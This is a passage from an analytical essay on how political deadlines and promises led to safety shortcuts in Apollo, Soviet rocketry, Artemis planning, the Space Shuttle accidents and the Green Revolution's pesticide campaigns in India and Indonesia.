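These figures combine targets rather than test results, and they don't rule out an earlier analysis that produced a number below 5%. But they show that in July 1965 NASA was openly recording unwelcome numbers, at least inside the program. Its reliability office planned to publish its first predictions for the landing mission in the next quarterly report. If an administrator did forbid such work, the ban either came later than "early in Apollo" suggests or was far from complete.

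Scholars support the broader claim that NASA lost faith in these methods. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, explain that Apollo's analysts made cautious assumptions about each subsystem and combined them, which greatly exaggerated the total risk. For example, if a mission depends on 100 subsystems, each with a true failure chance of 0.1%, it succeeds about 90% of the time. If analysts assume a 3% failure chance for each, the calculated chance of success falls to 4.8%.

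Seven Apollo crews set out to land on the Moon and six succeeded. If each mission's chance of success had really been 5%, a record that good would occur only about once in ten million tries. The crews' survival is weaker evidence about the risk of death, because all seven would come home safely 75% of the time if each crew faced a one-in-25 chance of dying, and almost half the time even at one in ten.

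Managers had a good reason to ignore such implausible figures, apart from any wish to avoid alarming the public. They relied instead on failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part could fail and the effects of each failure. This helps engineers find weak points but does not estimate how likely the whole mission is to fail. According to Jones, the head of Apollo reliability and safety concluded that "Statistics don't count for anything". NASA kept much of this attitude when it designed the Space Shuttle.

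### Soviet anniversaries and secrecy

Soviet engineers also worked under political deadlines, but their leaders could hide a failure. On 24 October 1960, a rocket exploded at the Baikonur launch site in Kazakhstan. Estimates of the death toll range from under 80 to more than 120, and the dead included Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the head of the Soviet missile forces. The rocket had leaked fuel and developed electrical faults. Nedelin had technicians repair it while it was still fully fueled, and a stray command lit the second-stage engine as they worked.

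The rocket that killed Nedelin was a prototype nuclear missile, the R-16. The government announced that he had died in a plane crash, and some Western writers later thought the rocket had been carrying a probe to Mars. *Challenge to Apollo* (2000), Asif Siddiqi's history based on newly available Russian documents, diaries and memoirs, describes strong pressure from Moscow to get the missile flying as the anniversary of the Revolution, 7 November, approached. Nobody had promised that the R-16 would improve ordinary life, so officials could clearly take very dangerous shortcuts without a utopian vision.

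The first three launches of the Soviet space program's new Soyuz spacecraft, all without crews, failed in serious ways. One craft could not hold its position in orbit, one rocket caught fire on the pad, and one capsule came down with a hole burned through its heat shield. Vladimir Komarov took off anyway in Soyuz 1 on 23 April 1967. One of the spacecraft's solar panels did not open, and controllers brought him home early. His main parachute stuck in its container, and he died when the capsule hit the ground.

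Siddiqi documents that party leaders put pressure on the program's managers. No Soviet crew had flown for two years, while the Americans had completed ten Gemini flights. The evidence is much weaker for the familiar story that Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, ordered the launch as a spectacle for May Day. General Nikolai Kamanin, who oversaw cosmonaut training, wrote in his diary that he was not fully confident of success but saw no strong enough reason to object. His entry suggests that those involved had come to accept their doubts, more than that they were following an order they knew to be reckless.

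A former KGB officer's memories, published decades later in a popular biography of Gagarin, are the main source for a more dramatic version, in which Komarov flew to certain death to save Gagarin, his backup, and cursed Soviet officials as he fell. Siddiqi has questioned that account, and a transcript of Komarov's radio messages shows him calm during the return. Engineers did not know about the parachute fault, but they took a shortcut by putting a man in a spacecraft that had never flown properly.

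NASA also put a crew on a rocket whose previous flight had gone wrong, but its engineers had found the faults and tested the repairs, and the spacecraft had just completed a successful flight. Public attention probably encouraged this care, since the death of another crew would have brought scrutiny from Congress and the press within days. Soviet officials, by contrast, did not admit the truth about Nedelin's death until 1989.

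They also concealed the death of Valentin Bondarenko, a trainee cosmonaut who was fatally burned in an oxygen-rich test chamber in March 1961. Some writers believe that news of his death might have saved the Apollo 1 crew. That seems doubtful, because NASA already had Roth's warning and did not act on it.

### Acceptable risk for the Artemis landings

NASA now plans to land astronauts on the Moon again in 2028 through its Artemis program. It has limited the acceptable risk of losing the crew to one in 40 during lunar operations and one in 30 for the whole mission, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* (2026). These limits leave a risk of about one in 117 for the launch, the journey and the return to Earth. If NASA flew ten missions at the one-in-30 limit, it would have a 29% chance of losing at least one crew.

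Apollo's official goal was more than 30 times stricter than the Artemis limit. But NASA never showed that Apollo met it, and the inspector general estimates that Apollo crews actually faced a risk of one in ten. The Artemis limit is close to the one-in-25 figure that Apollo's own reliability office calculated in 1965, so it may reflect greater honesty about the risk of a lunar landing more than a greater willingness to take risks. Still, 1517's *1 in 30 Artemis greatness and risk* compares it with the much stricter limit of one in 270 that NASA requires for flights to the International Space Station.

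A limit means little unless tests show that the vehicle meets it. SpaceX and Blue Origin are building the landers. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks* reported gaps in testing and in the study of how a crew might survive an accident. NASA could not rescue astronauts stranded on the Moon. According to *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS*, the inspector general also found that NASA's uncrewed landing tests depart from the principle of "test like you fly".

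The schedule has political deadlines much like Kennedy's. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, wants a landing before President Trump leaves office in January 2029 and before China lands its own astronauts. In October 2026, NASA's outside safety panel said it would formally ask him to re-examine the first landing mission, Artemis IV. *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (Smith, 2026) reports that the panel was worried about how many things the flight would attempt for the first time, including using landers that must refuel in space. One member said SpaceX's lander would need 22 launches to supply its fuel. Elon Musk, the company's head, estimated six to eight.

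The next day Isaacman (2026), in *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026*, said that NASA would not "delude" itself into thinking that more time, more money and fewer flights made its work safer. He noted that Apollo landed on the Moon nine months after the end of its first crewed flight. Frequent flights do keep teams in practice, and the safety panel also wants a steady pace. But those nine months followed a 20-month halt in crewed flights, during which NASA rebuilt the spacecraft and flew the Saturn V twice without a crew.

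In February, Isaacman also added a test by turning Artemis III, originally the first landing, into a 2027 flight in Earth orbit to practice docking with one or both landers. The panel welcomed the change. Before Artemis IV, NASA will require one uncrewed lander to touch down on the Moon and restart its engine, though not to take off and return to orbit. Apollo crews flew the lunar module in Earth orbit and then in lunar orbit before the first landing, but NASA never landed one without a crew, so the module's first takeoff from the Moon carried Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin.

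## How the promise of routine spaceflight shaped the Space Shuttle

Apollo had money for extra tests and time to recover from a fatal fire, but the Space Shuttle program had much less of both. To win approval, NASA promised cheap, frequent flights, and then tried to keep a schedule that depended on that promise. Accidents destroyed Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, each killing a crew of seven.

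### Selling the shuttle on cost

NASA first wanted the shuttle as a ferry to a space station, within a much larger program of exploration. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the agency hoped to have a 12-person station by 1975, followed by stations for 50 and then 100 people, outposts on the Moon and expeditions to Mars. President Nixon rejected these plans with little hesitation and told his staff to cut NASA's budget as far as politics allowed. The shuttle was the only new human spaceflight program NASA could still hope to start, but it no longer had a station to visit.

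NASA therefore argued that the shuttle would save money. If one reusable vehicle launched all of the country's military, scientific and commercial satellites, each launch would cost far less. The projected savings depended on about 50 flights a year.

The number of flights mattered because much of a launch program's cost stays the same however often it flies. If the program costs F a year to maintain and each flight adds m, the average cost of a flight in a year with n flights is

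F/n + m.

By promising a low price per flight, NASA had in effect promised to fly very often, because each year's fixed costs were spread across that year's flights. For example, if fixed costs are 500 a year and each flight adds 5, the average cost per flight is 15 with 50 flights a year but about 61 with nine.

At the start of 1972, NASA's leaders told the White House that they could develop the shuttle for $5.15 billion and fly it for $7.7 million a mission. By the end of 1985 the results looked quite different. (The orbiter is the winged part of the shuttle, which carries the crew.)

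| | Promise | Result by 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per flight | $7.7 million | More than $140 million, or about $53 million in 1971 prices |
| Time to prepare an orbiter for its next flight | 10 working days | 67 days on average |
| Flights per year | 50 | 9 |

With 67 days on the ground between flights, NASA's four orbiters could have made at most about 22 flights a year, even if every mission had landed the day it launched.

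Many people in the White House budget office knew in 1972 that NASA's economic studies were too optimistic. Nixon had other reasons to approve the shuttle. It would create jobs in important states in an election year, and NASA's administrator, James Fletcher, had called it "unthinkable" for other countries to have people in space while the United States did not. Nixon told the public that the shuttle would revolutionize transportation into nearby space "by routinizing it".

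The promise of cheap flights may therefore have done little to persuade the president, but his budget staff and Congress remembered it and expected NASA to keep it. A hopeful estimate had become a requirement, as in van Lente's account of technological promises.

### A design to fit the budget

NASA could not reach 50 flights a year without military satellites, so it had to build a vehicle that suited the Department of Defense. The department wanted a cargo bay 60 feet long and the ability to return to a West Coast launch site after one polar orbit. Because the Earth would turn during that orbit, the shuttle would have to steer about 1,100 miles east during its descent, which required large wings and a stronger heat shield. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that trying to satisfy every customer made the shuttle inherently riskier than a vehicle with more realistic goals.

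In May 1971 the budget office limited development spending to $5 billion over five years, and NASA gave up its plan for a fully reusable vehicle. NASA also chose solid-fuel boosters, which were cheaper to develop than liquid-fuel ones, although it expected them to cost more to operate. No earlier crewed spacecraft had used solid-fuel boosters, and the failure of a joint in one of them later destroyed Challenger.

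NASA kept the Shuttle's development costs within about 15% of the estimate, a smaller overrun than the average Flyvbjerg found for road and rail projects. It did this partly by accepting higher operating costs and more danger later.

The promise of routine flight directly affected the shuttle's provisions for crew escape. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that early planners thought the shuttle, like an airliner, would not need a crew escape system. NASA installed ejection seats for the two pilots on the first four orbital flights, then disabled them. Later crews, which had four or more members, had no escape system until after the Challenger accident.

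Planners also had practical objections to an escape system. It would have been heavy, expensive and hard to engineer, and pilots who ejected during launch might have passed through the boosters' exhaust. The system NASA added after Challenger worked only while the shuttle was gliding under control, so it would not have saved the Challenger or Columbia crew. The lack of an escape system is evidence of NASA's confidence, but it does less to explain why the astronauts died.

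NASA also broke with earlier practice by putting astronauts on the shuttle's first orbital flight. It had tested the engines, boosters, fuel tank and orbiter separately on the ground and relied on calculations to certify the complete vehicle. John Young and Robert Crippen took off on 12 April 1981 and returned safely two days later. Columbia lost 16 of its heat-resistant tiles, and another 148 were damaged. Flying a crew so early shows that NASA tolerated more risk than in previous programs, but it was a safety shortcut only if NASA's own experts thought an uncrewed flight was necessary.

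### Operational after four flights

NASA was trying to look on schedule before the shuttle flew. In March 1979 it moved Columbia from the factory in California to the launch site in Florida with about 6,000 of its 30,000 tiles still missing. Problems with the tiles and engines kept it on the ground for two more years.

On 4 July 1982, as Columbia landed from its fourth mission, President Reagan announced that the shuttle would be "fully operational" from the next flight. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA wanted this so early because it hoped for quick approval of a space station, which would not move forward while the shuttle still counted as experimental, and because it faced competition from Ariane, a European rocket, for commercial satellites. NASA offered commercial launches for $42 million each, less than a third of what they cost.

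The following year NASA's administrator, James Beggs, cited the shuttle's operational status to argue that work on a space station, NASA's next big project, could begin at any time. "The point that we have made is that the Shuttle is now operational," he said.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission, examined how the promise of routine spaceflight affected the people preparing flights. One early plan called for a mission every week. By 1985 NASA had reduced its goal to 24 flights a year by 1990, but even nine flights strained its staff and equipment.

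The shuttle program was short of spare parts, for example. Managers cut $83.3 million from the $285.3 million that its logistics program needed, and when the stock should have been complete, only 32,000 of the 50,000 required items had arrived. Technicians took parts from one orbiter to fit another, including 45 of the about 300 parts that Challenger needed before its last flight. Each exchange required extra work and risked damaging something.

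Astronauts were also running out of time to train. NASA had scheduled 15 flights for 1986, and its two simulators could prepare crews for at most 12 to 15 a year. Astronaut Henry Hartsfield told the commission that, for the first time, "somebody was going to have to stand up" and demand a delay because a crew was not ready. Many ground workers worked at least 72 hours a week. On 6 January 1986, fatigue contributed to a serious loss of liquid oxygen less than five minutes before a planned launch.

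Frequent flights left less time to learn from each one. NASA held the formal readiness review for Challenger while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. Four days later, inspectors found that hot gas had damaged seals in that shuttle's boosters, the same kind of fault that destroyed Challenger nine days afterward.

The commission found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed the agency to launch Challenger. It questioned everyone who had played an important part in the decision and investigated a rumor that the crew was to speak to Reagan during the State of the Union address. Nobody had planned such a conversation. The pressure came from commitments NASA had already made to its customers and the government.

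Richard Truly, who ran NASA's human spaceflight program when the shuttle returned to service, said of its official label, "I don't think calling it operational fooled anybody within the program." The commission thought managers may have forgotten that they were flying an experimental vehicle. Either way, they were working to a schedule designed for an operational vehicle, so recognizing that the shuttle was experimental would not have given them more spare parts or time.

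### How a damaged seal came to seem acceptable

Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, built the boosters in segments. Each joint between segments had two rubber seals called O-rings to hold in the hot gas, with the second as a backup. The gas was not supposed to damage either ring, but on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, it eroded part of one.

*NASA Cultures* (2006), by Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who worked for the Columbia board, describes how engineers then examined the ring and calculated that it could lose more rubber and still seal the joint. NASA accepted the damage and kept flying. When erosion happened again, engineers compared it with the damage they had already accepted, although the original design had not allowed for any. As they found more erosion, they widened the range they considered acceptable.

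Other evidence reassured them. A flight with damage was often followed by flights with little or none, so they seemed to have fixed the problem. They blamed some of the worst cases on unusual conditions that would probably not recur. Eventually erosion was so common that it seemed to be part of how the boosters worked. Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, reported that gas had eaten a third of the way through one O-ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of a full radius, so officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to finding a crack a third of the way through a beam on a new bridge. The designers had not intended the beam to crack at all, so the remaining two-thirds was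 no safety margin. Nobody understood why the erosion varied, and the next flight might have three times as much.

Senior managers rarely saw how uncertain the original judgments were. Project staff told them that the risk was acceptable, and the formal reviews before each launch confirmed it. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy" because the way NASA divided its work could hide a problem even if nobody meant to.

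By 1985 the warnings were much harder to miss. In January a shuttle took off after three unusually cold nights in Florida, and gas got past the first O-ring in a joint and reached the second. Engineers wanted better data on how cold affected the seals, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the work had low priority because such cold seemed unlikely to return. On 31 July Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, wrote to the company's vice president for engineering about erosion and possible failure of the O-rings. He wrote the memo, which the Online Ethics Center has published, to make sure that management was "fully aware" of the problem. Engineers began work on a permanent repair while NASA continued to fly the shuttle.

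The cold returned on the night before Challenger's launch. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. During a conference call among 34 people in three places, NASA managers challenged the engineers' evidence. The engineers were worried but lacked the data to prove that the seals would fail. Thiokol's managers overruled them, and Challenger took off on 28 January 1986 at 36°F. A joint in the right booster leaked, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight.

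The Columbia Accident Investigation Board cites the Rogers Commission's finding that NASA had required Thiokol "to prove that it was not safe to launch". Normally the company would have had to show that it was safe. There was too little data on cold weather to prove either, so the decision depended on who had the burden of proof.

The final decision was clearly a safety shortcut, because managers went ahead against the advice of the engineers who knew the boosters best. The earlier decisions are harder to judge, because engineers had often agreed that the erosion was acceptable. Vaughan began her research expecting to find that managers had broken NASA's rules, but she told Columbia Magazine that they had consistently followed them.

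The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident was more critical, finding that managers at NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognize the faulty joint design, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. As the joint problems became worse, NASA also played them down in briefings to management. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA center responsible for the boosters, Thiokol's engineers testified that they had been discussing the joints for years, especially their behavior in cold weather.

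Feynman likened the repeated launches to Russian roulette. In a chapter that Vaughan largely wrote, the Columbia board objected that someone playing Russian roulette knows the next shot may be fatal. This objection is a fair defense of the early flights, when the damage was limited and engineers thought the second O-ring would protect the joint, but it is much less convincing for those after the summer of 1985.

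The promise of frequent flights influenced which faults NASA would halt flights to address. Vaughan notes that the agency always halted flights for problems that clearly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct. But the schedule and budget did not allow a thorough study of an ambiguous fault that the shuttle seemed to be surviving. NASA treated O-ring erosion as this kind of fault until it killed the Challenger crew.

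### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Feynman pointed out that engineers put the odds of losing a shuttle on a given flight at about 1 in 100, while managers put them at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' odds, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

Managers often cited past success, but the shuttle had flown too few times to support their estimate of a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a shuttle on any flight. If the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was right, NASA still had a 79% chance of completing its first 24 flights without a loss. Those 24 safe flights were therefore only slightly stronger evidence for the managers' estimate than for the engineers'.

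The shuttle used two solid-fuel rockets. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had studied almost 2,900 flights of such rockets and found 121 failures, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought great care might reduce this to somewhat less than 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. NASA officials replied that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

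Engineers disagreed with one another as well as with managers. Engineers at the manufacturer estimated the chance of a main engine failure at 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall center estimated it at 1 in 300, and an outside consultant thought one or two in 100 was reasonable. NASA's managers again said 1 in 100,000.

Standards for these engines had also slipped. Under the original rule, an engine part was approved for only half as long as two test samples had run without failing. After inspectors found cracks in turbine blades at the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the limit at that same running time. In later tests, cracks appeared as early as 1,150 seconds.

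The shuttle's flight software was an exception. Programmers checked each new line of code, then larger sections, then the complete system. A separate group then tested it as a demanding customer might, looking for faults. This group had found errors only about six times, and each time the cause was carefully studied. Managers had recently suggested cutting the tests to save money, which Feynman opposed.

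The software team kept its standards while working under the same promises as the rest of the program. Pressure to fly did less harm where independent testers looked for faults and treated each one as serious, even if it had not yet caused an accident.

Feynman suggested that the managers may have given their figure to assure the government of NASA's success and keep its funding, or that they may have sincerely believed it. He was especially troubled that the figure encouraged ordinary citizens to fly as if the shuttle were as safe as an airliner. Challenger's crew included Christa McAuliffe, a high-school teacher.

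NASA later reassessed the early flights and found them far more dangerous than even the engineers had thought. According to collectSPACE, NASA estimated the chance of disaster at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, the last of which was Challenger's final flight. At those odds, NASA had about a 7% chance of completing the 24 earlier flights without a disaster.

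*Shuttle Risk Progression* explains that analysts made these estimates by combining 30 years of flight experience with the latest version of the shuttle's risk model, so nobody in 1981 could have made the same calculation. Ignorance that honest engineers shared explains part of the early error, but it does not explain why managers were a thousand times more confident than the engineers who worked for them.

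### What Columbia repeated

NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months after the Challenger accident. It redesigned the booster joint, and Reagan stopped the use of the shuttle to launch commercial satellites. Officials also stopped describing the shuttle as operational in the way an airliner is.

On 16 January 2003, a piece of foam insulation came off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. The damage caused the shuttle to break apart over Texas as it returned on 1 February.

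The history of the foam resembled that of the O-rings. The design requirements did not allow foam to strike the orbiter, but NASA had accepted such strikes since the first flights. In October 2002 a large piece hit one of the boosters. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers first set the deadline for corrective action after the next flight, then postponed it until after Columbia's. During Columbia's mission, engineers asked for satellite images of the wing. Managers refused, partly because the engineers had not used the proper channels, and again expected them to show that the shuttle was unsafe.

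Before Challenger, worried engineers had written memos about their concerns, but the board found no comparable memos about the foam before Columbia. From the beginning, NASA had expected to replace damaged tiles, so foam damage looked like a maintenance expense. The engineers who did become concerned raised the matter when the crew was already in orbit.

The shuttle budget had also lost about 40% of its purchasing power in a decade, and NASA had repeatedly taken money from it to cover overruns on the International Space Station. Managers were trying to meet a February 2004 date for launching a section of the station. The Rogers Commission had recommended a safety office with authority throughout the agency, independent of the programs it monitored. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had created the office without giving it that authority, and that the agency's safety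 staff still depended on those programs for funding.

By 2003 NASA had abandoned much of its original promise, including selling launches to satellite companies and aiming for 24 flights a year. Yet it was again accepting a known fault while trying to keep a schedule it could barely afford. The public image of spaceflight as routine therefore cannot fully explain both accidents.

### Too much vision or too little money

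The Columbia Accident Investigation Board listed the "lack of an agreed national vision" among the accident's causes. This finding complicates the idea that hopeful visions encourage shortcuts, because it suggests that NASA needed more vision. FlightGlobal's *The Columbia Shuttle disaster was a symptom* similarly attributed the disaster to the lack of a clear vision for human spaceflight.

The vision the board found missing was an agreed goal that Congress would fund, rather than a hopeful public picture. Kennedy's Moon landing had been such a goal. It served American interests in the Cold War, and Congress paid for it accordingly. No later president had given NASA a mission of similar importance that Congress would fund. NASA had to seek support from many groups with different demands, and was left, in the board's words, "straining to do too much with too little". A statement from a U.S.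 House of Representatives hearing cited both the missing vision and NASA's reluctance to assess realistically what it could do on a limited budget.

NASA kept pursuing a space station and Mars missions after Nixon rejected them. It called the shuttle operational after four flights partly because it wanted a station, and in the 1990s some of the shuttle's money went to the station. NASA could have reduced the strain on the shuttle by giving up some of these ambitions. The Apollo fire had already shown that an agreed national goal does not guarantee safety.

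The best explanation is that NASA made promises to keep its astronaut program alive and did not have the money to fulfill them safely. This accounts for the cheap boosters, the impossible flight rate and the shortage of spare parts. It also accounts for the Columbia accident, when the pressure to fly came from the space station's schedule instead of satellite customers, but money was still short. The vision of routine flight came largely from this effort to save the program, since NASA turned to the economic argument only after losing its larger plans. But the promise also had effects of its own, most clearly the belief that a vehicle as safe as an airliner would need no escape system.

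If NASA had told the White House in 1972 that the shuttle would cost several times as much per flight as projected and fly much less often, the government might have refused to build it. Feynman thought NASA should be honest about costs and schedules even at that risk, so that citizens could decide how to use their limited resources.

After Columbia, President George W. Bush gave NASA the vision it had lacked by directing it toward exploring Mars. Vaughan reports that the government did not provide enough money both to pursue this goal and to make the changes the shuttle needed. NASA planned to give up the Hubble Space Telescope and eventually the shuttle, but the space station still depended on shuttle flights, and budget and schedule pressure continued.

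## The Green Revolution and the cost of delay

Supporters of the Green Revolution thought that people would die if a planting season was lost, whereas a late shuttle launch mostly cost money. Their promise to end hunger therefore made waiting look more dangerous than going ahead. They had good reasons to hurry with the new seeds, but some governments also rushed farmers into spraying chemicals that did little for yields and, in Indonesia, helped destroy crops.

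### Why waiting seemed criminal

Many experts in the late 1960s expected mass famine. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s and 1980s whatever anyone did. According to *Reason* magazine, he also said he had "yet to meet anyone familiar with the situation" who thought India would be self-sufficient in food by 1971.

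Norman Borlaug, an American plant breeder who had worked on wheat in Mexico since the 1940s, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970. The citation credits him with giving "a well-founded hope" (Nobel Prize, *Nobel Peace Prize 1970*). In his lecture, *The Green Revolution, Peace, and Humanity* (1970), Borlaug said that half the world's people were hungry and that anyone who permitted future famines would be guilty of criminal negligence. He also said that the tropics had sunlight and other natural advantages, and that "it will be criminal to delay further" in turning them into wealth for the poor.

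This reversed the usual burden of proof. Critics who wanted more evidence about the new farming methods now had to justify a delay during which people might starve.

"We never waited for perfection in varieties or methods," Borlaug said of the Mexican program, which gave farmers the best seed available each year and improved it later. India and Pakistan began testing Mexican wheat in 1963 and repeated the tests in 1964. In 1965, India imported 250 tons of seed and Pakistan imported 350 tons for wider trials on farms. India then bought 18,000 tons in 1966, and Pakistan bought 42,000 tons in 1967. Borlaug estimated that these purchases brought the benefits forward by three to five years.

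In *Mankind and Civilization at Another Crossroad*, a lecture to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, Borlaug (1971) denied that the imports had been "a wild irresponsible risk". The record supports him on the wheat itself, since both governments tested it for several seasons before buying in bulk. But those trials could not show what decades of heavy fertilizer and pesticide use would do to wells, insects or people's health.

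Borlaug told his Nobel audience that the Green Revolution "has not transformed the world into Utopia" and had only given humanity a "breathing space". He said that if governments carried it out fully, it could feed people for about three decades, but population growth would have to slow during that time.

### A package of seed, fertilizer, water and spray

Traditional wheat and rice plants are tall, and when farmers gave them a lot of fertilizer, the heads of grain grew so heavy that the plants fell over. Breeders solved this by crossing productive varieties with dwarf ones, using a Japanese wheat called Norin 10 and a short rice from Taiwan. According to Borlaug, the highest wheat yields in Mexico under ideal conditions then rose from about 4.5 tons a hectare to nine.

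The new seed needed fertilizer to be worth planting. Borlaug said that each kilogram of nitrogen produced about 10 kilograms of extra grain with tall wheat and 20 to 25 with dwarf wheat. At 100 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, a farmer would therefore gain about one ton per hectare from the old seed and 2 to 2.5 tons from the new. Without added nitrogen, this advantage disappears. In a later talk, Borlaug (2001) said that the varieties alone "would have done very little" to change world food production.

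Fertilizer in turn required reliable water, and the whole system required good timing. By Borlaug's figures, a farmer who did everything properly could harvest twelve tons of grain from one hectare in a year, five of wheat and seven of rice, but late planting could cut the total to seven. Governments had to supply credit, irrigation and advice along with the seed.

Pesticides seemed to belong in the package for similar reasons. Close planting, heavy fertilizer use and two or three crops a year gave insects a constant supply of food, and large areas of closely related plants were vulnerable to the same pests. But Thorburn (2015), in *The Rise and Demise of Integrated Pest Management in Rice in Indonesia*, reports that while extra nitrogen clearly raised the yields of the new rice, a growing body of research found no measurable gain from extra insecticide. Officials who thought the package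 couldn't be split up had little reason to test its parts separately.

### Warnings before and during the rollout

Carl Sauer, a geographer at Berkeley who had studied Mexican farming, advised the Rockefeller Foundation in 1941, two years before its Mexican program began. He warned that aggressive American plant breeders "could ruin the native resources for good and all" by promoting their own commercial seed. Mexican farmers had bred many local kinds of corn over the centuries. If they all switched to a few commercial varieties, the local kinds might disappear, along with any resistance to drought or disease they carried.

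Something similar later happened with rice. According to the United Nations University's *Diminishing biotic diversity and increasing vulnerability*, Indonesia once had well over 8,000 traditional varieties, and the new rice displaced most of Southeast Asia's diversity in less than a decade. By the rainy season of 1989–90, six varieties accounted for all of Indonesia's irrigated rice. Scientists at the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) in the Philippines, which had bred many of the new varieties, stored traditional seed in a gene bank. This kept much of the genetic material available to breeders but did not protect fields planted with closely related varieties.

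Borlaug took the danger of crop disease seriously. He argued that the Mexican wheat resisted more diseases than the Indian varieties it replaced, and that Indian breeders were already adding new kinds of resistance. But he acknowledged that a blight had unexpectedly destroyed corn over vast areas of the United States in 1970, and he wanted permanent breeding and disease-monitoring programs to prevent similar outbreaks elsewhere.

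M. S. Swaminathan, the Indian scientist who did most to bring the dwarf wheat to India, recalls in *Science and Our Agricultural Future* that he gave a broader warning to the Indian Science Congress at Varanasi in January 1968. He said farmers and governments should not change traditional agriculture without first understanding the consequences of each change and building up scientific knowledge and training. Otherwise, he said in a passage reproduced by ANU Press, they might enter "an era of agricultural disaster rather than one of agricultural prosperity".

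Swaminathan's speech at Varanasi shows that someone could believe in the promise of the new wheat, help to introduce it and want more safeguards without asking India to stop. In an account published by Cambridge University Press, he describes proposing 1,000 demonstrations of the wheat in June 1964, all on small farms. He wanted poor farmers to run them because people would attribute success on a rich farm to the owner's money. By the time he spoke at Varanasi, India had already imported its 18,000 tons of seed.

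Other critics predicted before the program began that favoring large farms and wealthy farmers would widen the gap between rich and poor (Unger, 2014, *India's Green Revolution*). Leaders may have seen this as an advantage, because higher yields promised landowners more income and made it less urgent to redistribute their land.

### Borlaug's defense of DDT

Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) warned that insecticides often killed the predators and parasites that controlled pests, while the pests soon became resistant. Borlaug devoted much of his 1971 lecture to attacking the book and the "hysterical environmentalists" it had inspired. If they persuaded governments to ban farm chemicals, he said, the world would be "doomed but not by chemical poisoning, but from starvation".

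Borlaug's best evidence concerned malaria. Health workers sprayed the inside walls of houses with DDT to kill the mosquitoes that spread the disease. Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, had more than two million cases when its campaign began and only 17 in 1963, when it stopped spraying to save money. By his account, about two million cases had occurred before the country restarted the program in late 1969. He also cited the World Health Organization, which said that more than a billion people had escaped the risk of malaria over 25 years, mostly thanks to DDT. Delay did obvious harm here, and Carson's critics could fairly complain that she had said too little about it.

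Borlaug's main farming example was cotton. He had seen farmers grow it without insecticide in Mexico, where the boll weevil is native, and in West Pakistan, where the pink bollworm is native. Both pests ruined the crop even though all their natural enemies were nearby, so he concluded that farmers could not rely on biological control alone. He supported research into predators, resistant plants and sterile male insects, but thought that conventional insecticides were still necessary for 80 to 90% of insect problems.

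Borlaug feared that a ban on DDT would be the first of many, and he defended farm chemicals almost as a single product, calling fertilizers and pesticides "both absolutely necessary to cope with hunger". But spraying bedroom walls against mosquitoes, cotton against weevils and rice against planthoppers are different decisions, and evidence for one is of little use in judging the others. Carson's description turned out to be accurate for rice.

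### Indonesia and the brown planthopper

Indonesia was the world's largest rice importer in the 1960s. Its government responded with the BIMAS ("mass guidance") program, which supplied credit, seed, fertilizer, pesticide and instructions. During the 1970s and 1980s, average yields rose from about two tons a hectare to four and a half, the highest in tropical Asia. The country became self-sufficient in rice in 1984, and the following year the FAO gave President Suharto a gold medal.

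Farmers often had little choice about taking part. Those who bought seed on credit had to accept the fertilizer and pesticide that came with it. Thorburn reports that in some areas village officials cut down the crops of farmers who had not planted the newest varieties, or the army enforced the planting. A farmer and civil servant in East Java told Rice Today, IRRI's magazine, that the authorities treated resistance to the new rice almost as rebellion and that fields of traditional varieties sometimes burned.

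Instructors told farmers to spray at fixed intervals, whether or not they saw pests. The word for pesticide, *obat*, also means medicine, so spraying sounded like a way to keep plants healthy. Government spending on pesticide subsidies rose from $50 million a year in the 1970s to more than $150 million in the mid-1980s.

The spraying helped a small insect called the brown planthopper, which sucks sap from rice plants. It had been so minor a pest that two standard books on rice pests from the 1960s did not include a picture of it. Spiders and other predators normally ate most planthoppers, but the insecticides killed these predators more effectively than they killed the pest. Planthoppers lay their eggs inside the leaf sheath, where spray does not reach them, so the young hatched into fields with few predators.

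A female lays 200 to 400 eggs, and a generation takes only 22 days. If each female lays 300 eggs and half of the eggs are female, the population stays level when one egg in 150 survives to breed. If spraying kills enough predators for one egg in 20 to survive, the population grows by a factor of 7.5 in each generation and is more than 400 times larger after 66 days. These survival rates are only illustrative, but they show how a harmless insect could destroy a field within a single growing season.

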